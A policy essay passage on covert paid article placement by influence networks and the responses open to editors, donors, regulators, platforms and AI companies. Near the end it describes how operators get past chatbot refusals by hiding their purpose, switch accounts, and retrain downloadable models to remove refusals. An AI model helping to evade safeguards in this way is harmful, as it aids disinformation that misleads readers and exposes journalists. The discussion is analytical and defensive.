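AI also makes it harder for writers to stay anonymous under a pen name. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active users of the forum Reddit, it identified the account behind 69% of them. A dissident who has published a lot under her own name may be recognisable from one anonymous column, so an editor should warn her before running it.

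### Sharing the work

Invented authors usually submit to many outlets, so each editor who checks one repeats the others' work. If all 27 websites that carried Godsin had spent 43 minutes checking him, they would have spent about 19 hours in total. A shared desk could have checked him once and told every website. It could also build contacts at universities, which may answer a known organisation faster than an unknown website.

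DAIDAC argues for something like this. It says that meeting experts, calling their institutions and reviewing their past work are necessary but not enough, because these checks leave underfunded newsrooms to face a state-backed operation alone. It wants investment in regional verification infrastructure, and Amin wants newspapers to work with fact-checking groups. Parts of such a service already exist. Code for Africa, Dismislab and AFP have all investigated false authors, but they published their findings after the articles had run.

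A desk would need to answer within a day or so, or editors would stop asking. It would also need an appeals process, because a mistake could shut a real writer out of every member paper at once. Governments shouldn't run it, because officials in a country with little press freedom could declare an exiled critic fake or demand the real names behind pen names. The desk could reduce the risk of exposing those names by recording only that it had confirmed an author and deleting the documents.

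Nobody appears to have published an evaluation showing that a shared desk, or training in these checks, reduces the number of planted articles. Researchers could adapt Dismislab's method to test this. With the owners' consent, they could send articles by invented authors to 40 small papers, half of which had access to a shared desk, and count how many each group accepted. They would have to withdraw each article before it ran. Dismislab let its fake go online, and BDReports24, a Bangladeshi news site, republished it two days later.

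## What can funders, lawmakers, platforms and AI companies do?

Donors are the obvious candidates to fund a shared desk for checking authors. They already spend far more on journalism than the Company spent on buying articles, though they spread that money across many more purposes.

### Grants

The International Fund for Public Interest Media pools money from governments and other donors and gives it to independent outlets in low- and middle-income countries. Because the money is pooled, no single donor chooses the newsrooms, and the fund can survive one donor's departure. The fund's *A Moment of Truth* (2024) set a target of $150 million for three years' work. A 2026 call for applications from Armenia, Moldova and Ukraine offered two-year grants averaging about $200,000, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now* (2026).

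The Company spent about $2.4 million on media placements in ten months of 2024. The fund's target is $50 million a year. On 4 December 2026 the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, announced more than $18 million in grants (*More than $18 Million to Advance Global Journalism and Defend Press Freedom*, 2026). But donors pay for salaries, investigations and lawyers all over the world, while the Company needed only a few hundred dollars and one willing person for each article. One year of a $200,000 grant would buy about 150 articles at the Company's average price.

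Outbidding the Company everywhere would therefore be expensive. Giving $100,000 a year to each of the 35 French-language outlets that ran its articles in 2024 would cost $3.5 million, more than the Company was spending annually on placements worldwide. Donors would also reward the outlets that had sold space.

A much smaller grant could still change an editor's decision if the paper would lose it when caught. The small Central African paper in the earlier example faced a 2% chance of exposure, which would cost it 500,000 CFA francs. Refusing the article makes financial sense when

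0.02 × (500,000 + G) > F + 6,000

F is the fee, G is the grant money the paper has yet to receive, and 6,000 is the value of the reporter's time saved, all in CFA francs. The results below use an exchange rate of 600 francs to the dollar.

| Fee offered | Grant money the paper must have at stake |
|---|---|
| 50,000 francs (about $83) | $3,800 |
| $250 | $12,200 |
| $700 | $34,700 |

A typical grant from the fund is well above all three. Grants from smaller schemes might be large enough too. The International Fact-Checking Network gave 25 fact-checking groups an average of $30,000 each, according to Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis*.

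The 2% is a guess, and at 0.5% the smallest grant in the table would have to be nearly five times as large. The grant agreement would also have to ban undisclosed paid articles, and someone would have to check for them. The ban would work less well where a reporter keeps the fee and the paper loses the grant, although the reporter's colleagues would then have a reason to watch him. Nobody appears to have tested such a clause.

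The evidence on grants is about newsrooms' income. The International Fund for Public Interest Media made 48 new grants in 2025, taking the number of outlets it had supported to 144. Over an average of 17 months, 72% of them increased their income from other sources, by 26% on average, according to the fund's *New Data Shows Resilience of Newsrooms in the Global South*. The fund chose these newsrooms and reported the figures itself, with no comparison group of similar newsrooms without grants. Inflation could also account for part of the growth in some countries. Even if the grants caused all of it, newsrooms with more income may still run planted articles.

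Funders can invest instead of giving grants. The Media Development Investment Fund (MDIF) manages $119 million across 56 companies in 31 countries. Investors can reuse money that a company repays, but a village radio station run by volunteers has no profits to repay it from.

### Does donor money create its own dependence?

Donor money makes newsrooms financially dependent, as the 2025 aid cuts showed. A newsroom's own government can also cut off the money. Uganda suspended the Democratic Governance Facility, a donor fund, in 2021, so Uganda Radio Network lost one of its main partners four years before Washington froze US aid.

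Editorial dependence is harder to establish. Namusoga-Kaale and Fengler, writing for Megatrends Afrika, found a lack of empirical evidence that American aid had compromised newsrooms' independence, though they note that several commentators suspect it did. One commentator, Ahmad Abuhamad, argues that Western-funded outlets in the Arab world mostly reported social issues from a Western perspective. A donor can have this effect without asking to see an article, because it chooses which projects to fund. Grants for general running costs leave less room for this than grants for reporting on a chosen subject. The International Fund favours general grants.

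The fund's longer-term answer is to help set up national and regional journalism funds with independent boards. The International Fund for Public Interest Media's *Journalism Funds* (2026) presents these as a way to finance reporting as a public good. Local boards would know which newspapers were real and which existed to promote a politician. The new funds would still need money, and most of it would probably come from the same foreign governments at first. Ghana was the first African country to contribute to the International Fund, and France pledged €10 million, according to Media India.

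Diplomatic support has been easier to get. In October 2025, 29 states signed the French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Declaration on Multilateral Action for Information Integrity and Independent Media* (2025), and the number has since risen to 34. The declaration promises more resources, "including financing as appropriate", but does not commit any state to a particular sum.

Simon Allison of The Continent would rather persuade local philanthropists and advertisers to pay. Taxpayers are another local source, but Namusoga-Kaale and Fengler doubt that governments in fragile democracies want a press that can support itself. A government that pays newspapers directly can stop paying the ones it dislikes, and many governments already withdraw advertising this way. Officials would find it harder to withdraw tax relief from a single critical paper if every paper that met published criteria received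 it. South Africa has been considering tax incentives for the press.

### Subsidised news

Donors could also pay for the news itself. Uganda Radio Network appealed for €92,448, or about €770 for each of the 120 outlets it supplies. That is only a little more than the Company recorded for an average article in Ivory Coast. The appeal probably covered only part of the agency's costs, but even several times that sum would be cheap, because one reporter's work goes to every subscriber.

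The main objection is that this wouldn't replace much Xinhua copy. Uganda Radio Network covers Uganda, while Xinhua's free service is mostly useful for foreign news. Subsidizing AFP or Reuters for small papers would compete with Xinhua more directly, but African websites in Madrid-Morales's 2020 count already reprinted about eight French articles for every Chinese one. The subsidy would mostly pay for something the larger outlets already use. It could do more for the rural stations missing from that count, which may have no foreign news at all.

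Paying for local reporting still seems the better use of money. A station that can fill its bulletin with district news has less need for material from sources it doesn't know, and no foreign state supplies district news for free.

### Making platforms pay

South Africa tried to get the money from technology companies. Its Competition Commission spent over two years investigating how search engines, social networks and AI companies affect the news business. In November 2025 it announced that Google would provide 688 million rand (about $40 million) over five years, according to Reuters' *What are the key remedies in South Africa's antitrust probe involving Google?* (2025). The table uses the breakdown in *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report* (Markovitz, 2025). Markovitz directs a media think tank that took part in the editors' alliance lobbying the inquiry.

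| Part of Google's package | Who benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Digital News Transformation Fund | Small and community media | R152 million |
| Google News Showcase | National publishers and broadcasters | R355 million |
| AI Innovation Fund | Mainstream media | R135 million |
| Training | The whole industry | R11.6 million |

These add up to about R654 million, leaving R34 million unexplained. The year before, Google had already committed R114 million of the money for small and community media. Those outlets therefore get R38 million in new money, or about $2.2 million over five years, all in matching grants. The newsrooms least able to check a stranger's article gain the least from the settlement.

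The commission's provisional report recommended that Google pay up to R500 million a year for up to five years, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Penalizes Google, Meta for Antitrust Moves* (2025). The final package averages R138 million a year. The provisional report also suggested a 5–10% levy on the platforms if they didn't agree to pay, but the final report left it out. Markovitz (2025), in *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix*, attributes this partly to American threats of retaliation against countries that impose digital taxes. In return for accepting less, publishers avoided years of litigation. The commission can take Google to a tribunal if it doesn't pay.

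Google objects that it owes publishers nothing. In *A sustainable future for South African news requires innovation and collaboration*, it estimates that it sent them traffic worth R350 million in 2023 and earned less than R19 million from advertisements beside news searches. The revenue figure leaves out whatever Google gains because people who come for news also use it to search for other things, such as flights and shoes. The traffic figure rests on Google's own valuation of clicks, but publishers do want those clicks, so the objection has some force.

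The condition attached to the money may affect foreign placement more than the amount does. To get several of the largest benefits, including Google News Showcase, publishers must belong to the Press Council or its broadcasting equivalent. Independent Media, the main outlet for Manuel Godsin's articles, doesn't qualify. It rejoined the council in January 2024, and the council expelled it about ten months later for repeatedly refusing to accept rulings.

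The group appealed within weeks of the final report, according to Daily Maverick's *Independent Media wants Google bucks without Press Council oversight*. It argued that Google's conduct had harmed every publisher, and Daily Maverick, a rival, accepts that this argument is reasonable. The group also said that the condition would force it into an association of its competitors, and that it had its own ombudsman. The ombudsman's office lists no rulings for 2024 or 2025 and asks complainants for a R5,000 deposit, while a complaint to the Press Council is free.

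The condition is good because it makes a publisher answer to somebody outside the company without letting the state decide what is true. But the settlement gives the Press Council no money, and if the council collapsed, the test for receiving Google's money would no longer work.

### The Chad case

Chad used criminal law against journalists. On 5 March 2025, police arrested Olivier Monodji, who ran the newspaper Le Pays, at his office in N'Djamena and gave no reason, according to CPJ's *Olivier Monodji*. The authorities also jailed Ndilyam Guekidata, another editor at Le Pays, and Mahamat Saleh Alhissein, a state television reporter. They accused a fourth journalist, Ahmat Ali Adji of Toumaï Web Medias, but didn't detain him, according to an AFP report in African Insider (2025). Peruchon and Layan count all four as arrested. The case had seven defendants in total.

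The prosecutor suspected the detained journalists of giving the Wagner Group information about Chad's security and economy. He charged them with conspiracy, attacking state institutions and colluding with agents of a foreign power, and they reportedly faced up to 30 years in prison, according to International IDEA's *Journalists detained over ‘collusion’ with Wagner* (2025).

Most of the known evidence concerned publishing. Le Pays had run several articles alleging that Ukraine supported "terrorist" groups in the Sahel, and one about the opening of a Russian cultural centre. Alhissein had allegedly translated documents from French into Arabic. Some of the journalists admitted publishing sponsored reports that earned them 50,000 to 200,000 CFA francs each. The investigating judge wrote that Monodji had helped Russian agents publish propaganda for a fee. Monodji replied that the articles reflected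 his paper's editorial line, and that Chad's media regulator would have questioned them if it had seen a problem.

On 10 June the judge dropped the conspiracy and attack charges but kept the intelligence charge, which carries one to five years. The journalists stayed in prison, which broke international human rights law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Journalists in Chad Entitled to Pretrial Release* (2025). The prosecutor asked for two years, but on 8 July the court acquitted all seven defendants. By then Monodji had been in prison for just over four months, and the other two jailed journalists for about as long.

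The foreigners had gone home long before. Chad detained several Russians in September 2024, around the opening of the cultural centre. On 16 November three Russians and a Belarusian flew to Moscow after President Mahamat Idriss Déby ordered their release, according to Russian media reports summarised in *Russians, Belarusian held in Chad return to Moscow, media say* (Popeski and Donati, 2024). One was Maxim Shugalei, whom the European Union has sanctioned for overseeing Wagner's disinformation campaigns in Africa. Chad therefore held three local journalists for four months and Shugalei for about two months or less.

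Chad had real reasons to worry, since in 2023 the press reported evidence of a Wagner plot against its government, and Wagner was supporting armed groups in nearly all the neighbouring countries. But before the 2024 elections the same authorities had revoked media licences, banned reporting on political rallies and shut down the internet. A Russian connection gave them an unusually respectable reason to jail journalists, whether or not that was their motive.

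The arrests may still have discouraged other editors from taking such money. But the evidence against Monodji included an article about a cultural centre whose opening many other Chadian journalists also attended. An editor afraid of prison might stop covering Russia, or anything that could upset the government.

A better law would fine the person who hides the client's identity and leave the press regulator to deal with editors who did not know who the client was. Such a law would not have reached anyone in Moscow, but in Chad the people who made the offers were in the country and in police custody.

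### Registers and foreign-agent laws

A register of foreign influence requires people who work for a foreign government to declare it. The United States has had one since 1938, and China Daily's public filings show that it paid the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal millions of dollars. The register works for China Daily because the newspaper has an American office that would face penalties if it broke the law. It didn't help with Ervin B. Hoskins because the people who invented him had no American office to protect, and PeaceVoice had nothing to declare because it didn't know who they were.

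Governments often use "foreign-agent" laws against independent media. In April 2021 Russia's justice ministry labeled Meduza, an independent Russian news site based in Latvia, a foreign agent, and most of its advertisers left. Georgia's 2024 law required media outlets and charities that got more than a fifth of their income from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. El Salvador's 2025 law allows the government to tax foreign payments, including grants, at 30%.

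The Company, a Russian influence network, wanted a law like these in the Sahel, evidently expecting a law against foreign influence to help it. Peruchon and Layan examined one of its work plans for the alliance of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. The plan lists Tournons la Page, a network that campaigns for democratic changes of power, among the "pro-Western NGOs", and proposes having such groups "blocked", partly through a "foreign agents law".

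Its expectation makes sense because these laws mostly count foreign money that people admit to receiving. A grant from the International Fund appears in the fund's announcements and in the newsroom's accounts. Aubin Koutele's payment to the Burkinabe paper would not appear in any records.

A narrower law could apply only when the foreign client chose or approved the text. It would cover sponsored articles but not grants for general running costs. But a hostile prosecutor could claim that any foreign-funded article followed instructions, and a careful definition offers little protection in a country with weak courts. I think that is a good reason for such countries not to pass even a narrow version with criminal penalties.

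Sponsorship disclosure rules carry less risk because they apply to particular articles, not to people or organisations. Most existing rules put the duty on the outlet, which may not know who is paying the agency, as Pulse Live Kenya said after running the Company's articles. Lawmakers could require the agency to give the outlet the ultimate client's name in writing, and the outlet to print it. Enforcement would cost little, since a regulator could ask for the document after a complaint. An agency could invent a client, as somebody in Argentina may have done with the worried "businesspeople", but investigators could then use the false statement it had signed.

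### Platforms and aggregators

Platforms can remove the accounts that spread placed articles. Meta bases these removals on who controls an account and whether they hide their role, so it doesn't have to judge whether an article about Angola's president is true. Because Meta decides the cases itself and may remove genuine users by mistake, it should explain its removals and hear appeals.

Meta's removal of the Godsin network's 37 accounts and 29 pages probably had little direct effect on readership, because few people followed the pages and the articles were on newspapers' websites, which Meta doesn't control. Meta also can't sensibly remove everyone who shares the articles, since some are ordinary people linking to a newspaper.

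Meta's removal of an Iranian campaign in March 2026 gave OpenAI a useful lead, but it doesn't seem to have helped newspapers as much, since the wider operation kept placing articles. At very little cost, Meta could publish a list of every false byline it finds for editors to search.

News aggregators are a larger gap. MSN ran Godsin's articles because they came from a partner, Independent Media. An aggregator can't phone the author of every story, so it is reasonable for it to rely on a newspaper's editors. But when those editors make a mistake, the aggregator repeats it to a much larger audience, under a second well-known name.

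South Africa's settlement will extend this system. Reuters reports that Microsoft will add five national publishers to its MSN contracts. Markovitz lists several benefits that depend on Press Council membership, but an MSN contract isn't among them. Requiring membership for MSN contracts would have excluded Independent Media, which the council had already expelled by the time Godsin's Orania article appeared in September 2025.

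Aggregators could also write two duties into their contracts. A partner would have to report every retraction within a day, and the aggregator would then remove its copy and publish the correction in the same place. When a byline was found to be false, the aggregator would search all its partners' articles for it. MSN has already removed two Godsin articles, so it can remove copies by hand. The reporting rule would penalize partners only for hiding mistakes, which addresses small publishers' reasonable worry about losing income over an honest one.

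### AI companies

OpenAI's investigators look for suspicious accounts, ban them and share what they find. For over two years, the company has described some of these cases in public threat reports. The investigators have caught operations linked to or originating in China, Russia and Iran, as well as commercial ones.

Even a perfect ban on operators using ChatGPT would add little to the cost of a paid placement, because ChatGPT saves perhaps a tenth of that cost. A ban would raise costs more for an operator who sends out large numbers of free opinion pieces. Either kind of operator can usually open another account or switch to another product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

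AI companies could make their chatbots refuse such work, but most of the requests look innocent. Someone who asks for a shorter column about the Iran war and a polite email to an editor could be a propagandist or a retired teacher. ChatGPT can refuse to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister when the user reveals the purpose, but a careful operator wouldn't reveal it.

AI companies can't police models that run on an operator's own computer. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can read an operator's prompts and close the account. Other developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have released some of their models as files that anyone can download and run offline. The developer never receives the prompts, has no account to close and can't take the files back. The operator can also retrain the model to remove any refusals its developer built in.

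Governments could restrict downloads of AI models, but copies of the existing ones are already widespread. Downloadable models also let a newsroom in Kampala translate a confidential interview without sending it to an American company. Restrictions would hurt that newsroom more than a state agency with its own engineers.

The monitoring intrudes on users' privacy. An exiled journalist who asks a chatbot to polish a column under a pen name may look much like the Iranian operators, and outsiders cannot know how often investigators get such cases wrong. The companies should therefore require stronger evidence to publish a name than to close an account.

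Threat reports are most useful to editors when they identify the articles, as OpenAI's report on Sponsored Discontent did. OpenAI could send editors the false bylines and matching headlines as soon as it is confident of them, before it publishes a report. An editor warned in time could take down the first article and refuse the next one.
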